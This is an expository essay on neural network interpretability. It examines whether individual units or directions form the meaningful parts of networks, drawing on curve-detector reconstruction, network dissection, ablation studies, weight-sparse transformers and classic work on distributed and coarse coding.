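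A list of features may have the opposite problem, making good sense but leaving something out. In the earlier two-unit layer, an image with a cat face of strength 3 and a car front of strength 1 gave the activation vector (1.41, 2.83). If an analyst has found only the cat direction, rebuilding the vector from it gives (2.12, 2.12). The squared length of the original vector is 10 and that of the rebuilt one is 9, so by this measure the analyst has captured 90% of the activation. But the car reading has fallen from 1 to 0. If the next layer detects cars, the reconstruction has lost all the information that layer uses.

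It follows that a rebuilt activation vector needs a second check, in which the analyst feeds it to the rest of the network and compares the outputs. Even that tests only the values at one layer. To rebuild the computation, an analyst also has to say how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

Units may also explain more than their polysemanticity suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats a case study that earlier researchers did with cross-layer transcoders, which replace a language model's units with learned latents. It gets analogous results with the units themselves, though it acknowledges that units tend to be harder to interpret than latents. So the parts that rebuild the network can sometimes also explain it.

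### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

In the most demanding form of the test, the analyst has to understand a piece of the network well enough to write its weights without looking at the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for a family of ten units in InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the cat-and-car unit. Each of the ten responds to curved lines and edges in a particular orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

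The team's first article on these units, *Curve Detectors*, argues that if every unit were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a way to reverse-engineer networks completely. The article concedes that not every unit is meaningful. But curves are only a modest step beyond edges, which most researchers agree that networks detect, and artificial curves are easy to generate for experiments.

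The circuit builds curves in stages. The first layer detects short edges at various angles. Later units combine these into rough lines, then clean lines and simple curves, and finally into the full curve detectors. Olah and colleagues had already described the pattern of weights in the last step. A curve detector has strong positive weights from earlier line and curve detectors, and these weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. A detector for the top of a circle, for example, would have positive weights from detectors for a line rising to the right on the left side, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right side.

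The researchers used this account to write a short program that set the weights of a new network with five layers, hundreds of units and about 50,000 parameters. The job was manageable because each family of units consists of rotated copies of nearly the same detector, so someone who understands one member needs to learn little more to understand the rest. This reduces what an analyst has to understand by a factor of about 50.

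Cammarata and colleagues tested both sets of detectors on synthetic curves. The handmade units responded approximately as the natural ones did over a range of curvatures and orientations. This result counts against the idea that units never have recognisable subtasks. It is also much better evidence of understanding than a list of the images that excite each unit, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced a network that didn't detect curves.

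The reconstructed detectors don't cope with variations in colour and texture the way the natural ones do. Olah and colleagues had reported many smaller weights into the curve detectors whose role they didn't understand, and some of these may supply the missing robustness. Testing only on clean synthetic curves would not reveal this gap. The reconstruction also covered only ten units, which happened to be easy to describe, in an early layer of one image classifier. A polysemantic unit would be much harder to reconstruct.

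The experiment could not have shown that units are better parts than directions, because its target was the responses of ten units, and another division of the same layer would need a different target. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), sparse autoencoders trained on the early layers yielded additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. They also split some polysemantic units into cleaner pieces. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) criticizes both the units and the autoencoder latents for cutting a continuous range of orientations into separate slices, although the latents cover the range more finely. Its method learns a group of directions together as one block, which covers the whole range as a single connected region.

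So the same ability to detect curves has at least three proposed sets of parts. The handmade network supports the claim that the first set works, but it doesn't rule out the other two. This is roughly the situation Wimsatt described for organisms, except that here someone could in principle rebuild the circuit from each set and compare the results.

### Does a network have meaningful parts at all?

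Some philosophers think the search for parts may fail more completely. Ryan Nefdt raises the problem through compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Applying the principle requires knowing which parts are meaningful, and being a part isn't enough to make something meaningful. The words "man walked" are part of the sentence "a man walked into the room", but they aren't one of the grammatical phrases that make it up. Likewise, any group of units is part of a network, whether or not it means anything.

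Nefdt distinguishes a process that builds a whole out of meaningful parts from a finished product that someone can divide into such parts. He adapts an example about a child, Arthur, who knows when to say "Rain is falling" and also knows the sentence "This is an apple", but can't understand "This apple is falling". Arthur seems to have learned "Rain is falling" as a single piece. A linguist can still divide it into meaningful words, but Arthur didn't produce it by combining their meanings.

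Deep networks are more puzzling than Arthur, because with Arthur we at least know what the words are. Nefdt argues that we can't attribute either kind of compositionality to a network because its hidden layers are opaque. At most we can call its outputs compositional, if it generalises to new sentences in the right way. The curve circuit suggests that hidden layers aren't completely opaque. Researchers found candidate parts, worked out how they combine and tested their account by rebuilding the circuit. But detecting curves is much simpler than understanding a sentence, and a successful example in vision doesn't identify the meaningful parts of a language model.

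Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, disputes the assumption that hidden units stand for particular things in the world. He compares deep networks with two kinds of scientific model. In a simple regression, nearly every variable corresponds to something measurable, such as height or weight. A lattice gas model represents a flowing fluid as points that move in discrete steps on a grid. Most of its details correspond to nothing in the fluid, yet it can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow. Duede thinks deep networks are more like the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs have clear interpretations, but the available evidence doesn't justify a general belief that their hidden units, layers and weights do.

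Duede is unconvinced by the usual evidence. In one case, researchers who had trained a network to predict a property of materials reported that its first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that this interpretation assumes from the start that the layers have such contents. Saying that the contents are too complex for people to recognise does not help, because that claim needs at least as much support as the original one.

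Duede also considers a holist interpretation of distributed representation. If every weight on every unit takes part in representing every content, then "only the entire function can be said to represent any particular content", and changing any weight would affect every representation. He compares this to the Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Changing the signal at any one point affects the whole transform.

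This argument doesn't establish that networks lack parts. If a ReLU unit's sum is well below zero for some input, a small change to its weights doesn't affect later layers for that input. Even when a change does reach everything, its effects may be very unequal, as they are in Simon's building. The Fourier comparison also suggests looking for parts in a different set of coordinates. A pure tone is spread over the whole length of a recording but is a single frequency in the transform. Researchers who look for directions instead of units hope that something spread across many units can similarly be found in one place in other coordinates.

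Duede's more modest claim still holds. He grants that activations play functional roles inside a network, but objects to inferring from those roles that the activations represent things in the world. The ten curve detectors are good evidence that some units respond to curves, but they don't justify the general belief about hidden units that he rejects.

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation reply that researchers should find out which parts a network has instead of deciding in advance. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the curve detectors as a model for this. Their circuit formed during training and wasn't a module in the architecture. Researchers discovered it by identifying units with a consistent response and then tracing the weights that produce it. This method is decomposition and localization as Bechtel and Richardson described them, though they thought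 it might not work on this sort of system.

*Getting over Atomism* defends decomposition in neuroscience with a related argument. If a part can have different functions in different contexts, a system can have separable parts even when what each part does depends on its context and on the rest of the network. Neuroscientists could then keep the decomposition and state which function each part performs in which context, rather than infer from this dependence, as holists often do, that the system has no separable parts.

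This sometimes works for polysemantic units. When the two-unit layer stores its properties along the diagonals, an analyst could say that unit 2 measures cats when unit 1 is positive and cars when it is negative. This rule is correct for a cat alone or a car alone. But if a cat of strength 3 appears with a car of strength 1, unit 1 is still positive, and an analyst following the rule would interpret unit 2's output of 2.83 as a cat of strength 4 and no car. To get the right answer, the analyst has to combine the two outputs along the diagonal directions.

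## The case for individual units

Neuroscientists were arguing about single cells and populations long before deep networks existed. The neuron doctrine originally held that the nervous system consists of separate cells. Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) applied it to perception in five "dogmas". One is that understanding nervous function requires studying interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on the pattern of those interactions. Another is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. If few cells are active at a time, each must carry a good deal of meaning, so recording from one cell should be informative. Some psychologists built models on a similar principle, with one unit for each word or concept. The biological evidence is mixed. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues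 (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, cite human neurons that fire for one particular person or object, but also macaque neurons that respond to several aspects of a task at once.

### Why a nonlinear function favours the unit axes

The case for units in artificial networks starts with the nonlinear function. It can destroy information stored along directions that don't align with units, as in the cat-and-car example, and this makes the unit basis privileged. Training may also align features with units because this lets a single unit apply a threshold to a single feature.

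Suppose that evidence for a cat, with strength $p$, and evidence for a car, with strength $q$, are each often false alarms when their strength is below 0.5. A unit that receives only $p$, with a bias of −0.5, outputs 0 when $p = 0.4$ and 0.5 when $p = 1$, so it filters out the false alarm and still responds to the real cat. A unit on the diagonal receives $0.71(p + q)$. Two false alarms of 0.4 give it an input of 0.57, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so it becomes active although the image contains neither a cat nor a car. The network can apply a threshold to the cat evidence alone only if some unit's weighted sum contains nothing else.

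Rotating a layer's weighted sums before ReLU generally does not give the same result as rotating its outputs afterwards. The only invertible changes of coordinates that give the same result before or after ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, and neither changes the set of axes.

This argument is a reason to expect training to produce units that each represent one feature, but it doesn't guarantee that result. The unit that responds to both cats and cars is in a layer with ReLU, so something must sometimes outweigh the advantage of single-feature units. As de Varda and colleagues point out, an axis can be privileged without representing a single feature.

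### The exception in transformers

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers contain the units. Both read from the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers, then add their results back to it.

The argument for units applies inside an MLP layer but not to the entries of the residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts on those entries one at a time. Rotating the stream $x$ by $Q$ and counter-rotating the weights $W_1$ that read from it, as in the reconstruction test, leaves the input to the MLP units unchanged, since $W_1Q^{\top}Qx = W_1x$. Rotating the weights that write to the stream as well, with matching changes everywhere else, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Some normalisation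 steps rescale each entry by its own constant, but engineers can usually absorb those constants into the next layer's weights. The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is therefore the same for every rotation of the stream.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the same distinction from a different starting point. It argues that hard tasks have few good solutions, so separately trained networks should converge on similar ones. In a transformer, the theory predicts that this similarity extends to individual axes in the MLP and attention branches, but not in the residual stream.

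The axes of the residual stream are nevertheless slightly special. De Varda and colleagues compared the small language model Pythia-160M with other models, using 627 sentences. For each entry in one model's stream, they used some of the sentences to find the entry in the other model that followed it most closely, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated the comparison after rotating one of the streams at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference was small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs of models.

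De Varda and colleagues also matched stream entries to brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Correlations were again higher with the original axes for all 12 models tested, at 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. The original axes better matched linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word's meaning, in at least nine of the 12 models for each set of properties.

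A rotation fitted to the target did much better than the original axes in every model and for every target. Because it learned from the target, it marks an upper limit, and nobody would have found it without the answers. Still, one rotation fitted jointly to 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. The linguistic properties therefore lie mostly along directions other than the original axes, which de Varda and colleagues call "partially canonical".

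This slight preference for the original axes develops mainly during training, even though the loss does not depend on rotations. In five sizes of Pythia, the average gap between original and random axes was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, because it scales the change to each weight separately.

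For example, suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, where the gradient measures how fast the loss rises with each weight. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again changes both coordinates equally. Converted back to the original coordinates, this second step changes only the first weight. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system.

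*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained networks less well after random rotations of the whole parameter space in every setting tested, although the effect was weaker in ResNet-50, an image classifier. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads, where rotating two sets of weights together leaves the loss unchanged but Adam's updates still depend on the basis. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause some stream entries to receive most of their input from a few MLP units and so respond to the same things as those units, but they haven't tested this.

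### Are random directions just as meaningful?

The best-known dispute over units concerns image classifiers from the early years of deep learning. People still cite both sides' experiments, which together show that whether a unit counts as meaningful depends heavily on the test used.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a unit with the images whose activations extended furthest along a random direction in the same layer. They did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and for the image classifier AlexNet. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between high-level units and random combinations of them, but they judged the images by eye and gave no counts.

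Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, legs, wood and the colour black. For each unit they marked the parts of every image where its activation was among its highest 0.5%, then compared these with the labelled regions:

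$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area in both the marked and the labelled regions}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best concept. This standard is lenient, because two equally large regions need to share only about 8% of their area to meet it. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the comparisons between networks.

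They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and counted how many different concepts the units detected. When they rotated the layer at random, the count fell by 80%, although the rotation lost no information. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the concepts might have changed, but their number should have stayed about the same. Partial rotations showed a steady decline in the count. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a marked loss in a second network too.

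The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. In a layer with a clean cat unit and a clean car unit, the direction (0.71, 0.71) responds equally to both. If the most vivid cats in the collection have a strength of 10 and the most vivid cars only 5, the top images for this direction will all show cats, and an observer who sees only those images will think that it detects cats. Bau's measure is based on all the places where the activation is high and how well they fit one label, so it is more likely to expose the cars. A random direction in a large layer mixes many more units, but its top images can still resemble one another because similar images produce similar activation vectors. The count also fell by 80% rather than to zero, so some random directions did match a concept, and an observer who examined a few random directions could easily have found convincing examples.

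The rotation experiment therefore refutes the claim that units are no better than random directions, at least in the classifiers Bau and colleagues tested. It leaves open whether some other basis would be better than units. A random rotation is a weak baseline. In the residual stream, for example, the original axes do better than random ones but much worse than fitted ones. According to de Varda and colleagues, later work by Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that the unit basis of convolutional image networks comes much closer to the best rotation. If so, the case for units is stronger in vision than in language. The experiment also counted only labelled concepts, so a direction that detected something without an English name would not have been counted.

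### Important units and interpretable units

A unit that responds to beds might still contribute nothing to the network's answers. Ablation, which means removing the unit, can test this. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that removing units that respond mainly to one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units, and suggested that studying such units could be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy for each class.

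In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit whose top-activating images showed beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. These losses barely affect overall accuracy because it is an average over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Some losses would appear even if the damage were random, because this counts the worst of 365 classes for each unit. The stronger evidence is that the damaged classes usually matched the unit's top images. For instance, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered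 its accuracy by about 28 points on average, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect.

Zhou and colleagues also measured selectivity as $(m - m')/(m + m')$, where $m$ is a unit's average output for one class and $m'$ its average output for the others. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on other classes has a selectivity of 0.5. Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more on the class that was hurt most. Only the total size of a unit's weights was associated with a greater loss of overall accuracy, and that size is unrelated to whether people can identify what the unit detects.

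So interpretability and importance are separate properties, and importance depends on the outcome being measured. Ablation can also understate a unit's importance if another unit does the same job. But the class-by-class results show that units with a recognisable meaning often play the role their meaning suggests. Work on image generators also supports this. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), manipulating units revealed which objects can appear together in a generator's scenes.

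### Training networks to have readable units

Researchers can change how a network is trained to encourage clean units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 were nonzero by the end. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each step of the computation.

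Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes the axes matter everywhere, including in the residual stream. A unit with the weights (1, 0) reads one entry of the stream. After a 45-degree rotation, its weights are (0.71, 0.71) and it has to read two entries. A feature spread over a hundred entries takes a hundred nonzero weights to read, so a tight limit strongly favors storing each feature in one entry.

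To test whether this produced simpler circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they fixed as many nodes as possible at their average activation while keeping the task loss below a target. A node here is a unit, or a single entry that a layer reads, writes or uses in attention. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on the training data.

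One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections these parts have to the rest of the network.

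Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to measure how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

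Small circuits can be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. He then used the same search to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting the word "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. He found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". Some nodes also behaved differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model. One was active for male names in the full model, but in the circuit it went negative for female names instead.

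Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. A method that can remove any nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel out and reach the right answer by a route the network never takes. His search also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He thinks averages may have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines the same concern in larger models, with about 416 million parameters, trained at five levels of sparsity to predict steps in formal proofs.

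Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by removing one weight at a time. A language model writes a short rule for when the weight matters, based on the places where removing it changes the predictions most. They test the rule on text the language model hasn't seen, restoring the weight only where the rule applies and measuring how much of the lost performance returns. By their strictest standard, 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of Gao's models and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training thus makes a network easier to read part by part, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description.

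### Natural parts, or parts made to order?

These networks show that units can be good parts, but not that they are the natural parts of networks in general, because the clean units come from a constraint that ordinary training lacks. The clearest evidence comes from a different constraint, on activations. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model then described what activated each unit and used the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

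Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each unit in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's units. Two layers can therefore do nearly the same job even though only one has readable units. So whether units are good parts depends on how a network carries out its task as well as on the task itself.

The extra resources needed depend on the constraint. The sparse model on children's stories needed eight times as many MLP units as the dense model to reach the same loss. Weight sparsity requires far more resources. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler and the model worse. Barez and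 colleagues note that larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but nobody has sustained this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even with the extra resources, some units still serve several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little mixing may be useful to the network in its own right, or that their models are simply too narrow.

This drawback would matter less if sparse models could explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges between their activations. They found an entry in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment,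 on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridge translates a change in one entry of the sparse model into a change along a direction in the dense model, which can involve many entries, so the dense model may store as a pattern what the sparse model stores in one entry.

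## Distributed representations

The idea that a network might store a concept as a pattern over many units is much older than language models. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two kinds of code. In a local code, each thing the network represents has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

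A network can use both local and distributed representations, at different scales. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with each module representing things as patterns of activity across its units. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In Simon's terms, a module could be nearly independent even if the units inside it were not.

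### What patterns gain and lose

A conventional computer stores each item at an address. In the networks Hinton and colleagues described, a pattern that isn't active doesn't exist anywhere. The weights let the network re-create it from a fragment, because the units already on switch others on or off until the whole pattern settles. Each weight helps re-create many patterns, so no memory has its own separate location.

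Shared units also make the network generalise. Suppose each ape's pattern consists of one unit that all apes share and one unit of its own. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by raising the weight of each active unit from 0 to 0.5, which gives chimpanzees a score of 1. Gorillas now score 0.5, although the network has not been trained on them. If the network then learns that gibbons dislike onions, it lowers both of the gibbon's weights by 0.25, which reduces the gibbon's score from 0.5 to 0. The gorilla's score falls to 0.25, and the liking for onions becomes more specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's weights would not affect the gorilla unit.

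New concepts are also easier to add to a distributed code, because this takes only small changes to many existing weights. In a code with one unit per concept, a new concept needs a unit that already has the right connections. Hinton and colleagues imagined a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. The chance that any unit is connected to all six of a given set of units is one in a million.

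In a local code, $n$ units that are either on or off can represent $n$ items. A distributed code that uses every pattern for a different item can represent $2^n$ items with the same units, which is 16 items for four units and over a million for 20.

A distributed code can represent more items than it has units, but its patterns can become ambiguous when several items are shown at once. If four units represent an apple as 1100, a pear as 0011, a plum as 1010 and a fig as 0101, an apple and a pear together turn on all four units. So do a plum and a fig, so the combined pattern doesn't identify which pair is present. A local code with four units can represent only four items, but every combination of them has its own pattern. Four on-or-off units have 16 possible patterns, which a distributed code can use for single items and a local code uses for sets of items.

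A related difficulty, the binding problem, arises when items have several properties. Hinton and colleagues considered a dot in a plane, with one group of units for its horizontal position and another for its vertical. Two dots turn on two units in each group, but the active units don't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one.

Even one item at a time can cause trouble if a later unit has to respond to a combination. Their example uses letter strings, with a separate unit for each letter in each position. "Wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. A unit that takes a weighted sum of the letters can't tell the words from the nonwords, because

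$$s(\text{wig}) + s(\text{leg}) = s(\text{weg}) + s(\text{lig}),$$

where $s$ is the sum for each string. Both sides contain exactly the same letters, so the two words can't both be above a threshold while the two nonwords are below it. Adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem without giving every word its own unit.

### Coarse coding

Assigning one unit to each small region of the plane would solve the binding problem for dots, but distinguishing 32 positions along each axis would take about 1,000 units. In a space with $k$ dimensions, the accuracy of this local code grows only as the $k$th root of the number of units, so a million units would distinguish ten positions along each of six dimensions.

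Hinton and colleagues proposed coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a large region that overlaps many others. The set of active units pins down the position, because the dot must lie where all their regions overlap. To measure the accuracy, move the dot along a straight line. The pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a region, and the line crosses every region whose centre lies within one radius of it. For $n$ randomly placed regions of radius $r$, this gives

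$$\text{accuracy} \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

Suppose 1,000 units each respond to a dot within a different circular region of a unit square. If the regions have a radius of 0.02, a line across the square passes through about 40 of them, and the pattern of active units changes about 80 times along it. With a radius of 0.1, the line passes through about 200 regions and the pattern changes about 400 times, although each unit locates the dot much less precisely. Doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32 in six dimensions but gives no benefit in one dimension.

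Large regions can't separate dots that are present at the same time and close together. As a rough rule, Hinton and colleagues said that the diameter of the regions should be similar to the distance between these dots, so the larger regions above would need dots about 0.2 apart. Nearby positions turn on similar sets of units, so they have similar effects on later layers. This is harmless if the right response to a position is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours, which is usually true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale.

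### An arbitrary vocabulary

The link between a word's spelling and its meaning looks like the worst case for shared units, because similar spellings needn't have similar meanings. Hinton and colleagues showed that a middle layer can still do without a unit for each word. Each unit in their layer responds to a set of words, such as all those that begin with a certain letter, and supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element turns on only if all the active middle units support it. The probability that a wrong element turns on by chance is

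$$f = \left(1 - (1-p)^{w-1}\right)^u,$$

where $u$ is the number of middle units active for each word, $w$ is the number of words in each unit's set and $p$ is the proportion of words whose meaning includes the element. With $u = 10$, $w = 40$ and $p = 0.01$, the probability is about 0.00001, and the layer needs only a quarter as many units as there are words. If each element occurs in a tenth of all words, however, the probability rises to 0.85. Vague units work here only if the elements of meaning are rare.

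Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network on 20 invented words, with 20 units in the middle layer. A local code would have needed no more than 20 units, one per word, so the experiment was about how a distributed code behaves, not about saving units. After training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit usually made errors slightly more common for several words instead of making the network lose one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word. They compared this to deep dyslexia, in which a person with brain damage may read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

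Adding noise to the weights reduced the network's accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, but with retraining it recovered much faster than it had first learned. Its accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining, even though their meanings were random and unrelated to those of the retrained words. Every weight had helped to store every word, so correcting the weights for some words partly corrected them for the rest.

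### The localist reply

Mike Page argued in a "localist manifesto" published in 2000 that a localist model can contain distributed patterns, as long as it also has some units that each stand for one meaningful item, such as a word. These units can respond weakly to similar items, so the model can generalise too. Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that recordings from single brain cells fit local codes better than psychologists usually assumed, because some cells respond to very few of the things experimenters show.

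Hinton and colleagues had already conceded that if activity spreads from a concept's own unit to the units for similar concepts, many units are active in local models as well as distributed ones. They thought the main remaining difference was that a local code has one unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept, to which a network can easily attach a name. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton also grants that local codes are easy to understand, to learn and to associate with other things, but he objects that they are inefficient for things made of components. To represent a big yellow Volkswagen, a local code would need a unit either set aside in advance or created on the spot.

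The recordings are also weaker evidence than they seem. A cell that responds to one picture out of 100 may take part in representing about 100 things, if it responds to 1% of the 10,000 things a person can recognise. Removing a unit is a better test. If the unit alone stands for a word, removing it should destroy that word and leave the others intact, which is not what happened in Hinton's network.

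The dispute is hard to settle because whether a code is local depends on what it is supposed to represent. Zhou's bed unit looks like a local code for beds, but it is also one part of a distributed code for bedrooms. Removing it made an image classifier worse at recognising youth hostels and bedrooms.

### Two ideas under one name

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term covers two separate strategies, which he calls composition and superposition. His examples come from a 1989 article by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe about ways to represent coloured shapes with units that are on or off. The number of units needed for four colours and four shapes depends heavily on the code.

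| Code | Units needed | A red square turns on | A red square with a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | the unit for red squares | two units, with no ambiguity |
| Compositional | 8 | the units for red and for square | the same four units as a red circle with a blue square |
| Dense | 4 | an arbitrary pattern | possibly the pattern for something else |

In the compositional code, an object is spread over several units, but each unit has a clear meaning. The features are colours and shapes, which the network combines. An analyst can learn eight features instead of 16 objects, and the advantage grows quickly as the objects gain more properties. The dense code instead treats the 16 combinations as unrelated items and saves units by packing them into overlapping patterns, which Olah regards as the extreme case of superposition.

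The codes also differ in what a single later unit can select with a weighted sum. From the local code, it can select any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. It can't select that set from the compositional code, for the same reason that letter units can't separate "wig" and "leg" from "weg" and "lig", but it can easily read colours and shapes. With a dense code that uses arbitrary patterns, neither task is generally easy.

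A property that can be read from a code isn't necessarily one of its features. A linear classifier can detect "red" in the local code by adding up the activations of the four units for red objects, but Olah would not say that this code has a red feature.

Distributed codes are said to generalise to new cases and to represent more items than there are units. Olah argues that these benefits come from different strategies, composition and superposition, which compete for the same states. Four features that can occur in any combination have 16 combinations, which use up all the states of four on-off units. The apes that share a unit are an example of composition, while the vocabulary with random meanings is closer to superposition. A code can mix the two if most combinations never occur, because the unused patterns are then free for other features. One of Thorpe's codes does this by representing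 green as units A and B together and square as D and E together. Every unit in that code is polysemantic, but sums of units still correspond to single features.

Olah sets aside a trivial case in which the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units, as when the cat and the car are stored along diagonals. A rotation turns this into a local code. But whether the rotation is harmless depends on what the network does next. Paul Smolensky worked on this question in 1986.

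### One state, two sets of coordinates

Hinton's chapter appeared in a two-volume collection by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), which also includes a chapter by Smolensky on how to interpret such models. Smolensky treated the unit level and the concept level as two coordinate systems for the same space of activation vectors. The unit level describes a state by the activity of each unit, while the concept level describes it by how strongly each concept's pattern is present.

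Write the patterns for $n$ concepts as the columns of a matrix $P$. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a layer of $n$ units has exactly one description of each kind, and

$$h = Pc, \qquad c = P^{-1}h,$$

where $h$ lists the unit activities and $c$ the concept strengths.

Now let the network take a linear step, $h' = Wh$. In terms of concepts, the step is

$$c' = (P^{-1}WP)\,c,$$

which has the same form with different weights. Someone could treat each concept as if it were a unit, give it weights to the other concepts and predict everything the network does without mentioning the real units. Neither description has any claim to be the right one.

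Real units apply a nonlinear function, so the step becomes $h' = f(Wh)$ and

$$c' = P^{-1}f(WPc).$$

The function $f$ acts on one unit at a time, so predicting the next concept strengths requires converting the current ones to unit activities, applying $f$ and converting back. The concepts therefore don't generally form a network in which each one applies $f$ to its own weighted sum.

Two concepts can weaken each other even when the concept-level weights contain no connection between them. In a network with two units, the pattern for an apple might be (1, 1) and the pattern for a pear (1, −1). Each unit outputs its input, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Either pattern alone at strength 1 passes through unchanged. Together they add up to (2, 0), which the units limit to (1, 0), the pattern for an apple and a pear at strength 0.5 each. At the level of units, this happens because unit 1 has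 reached its limit.

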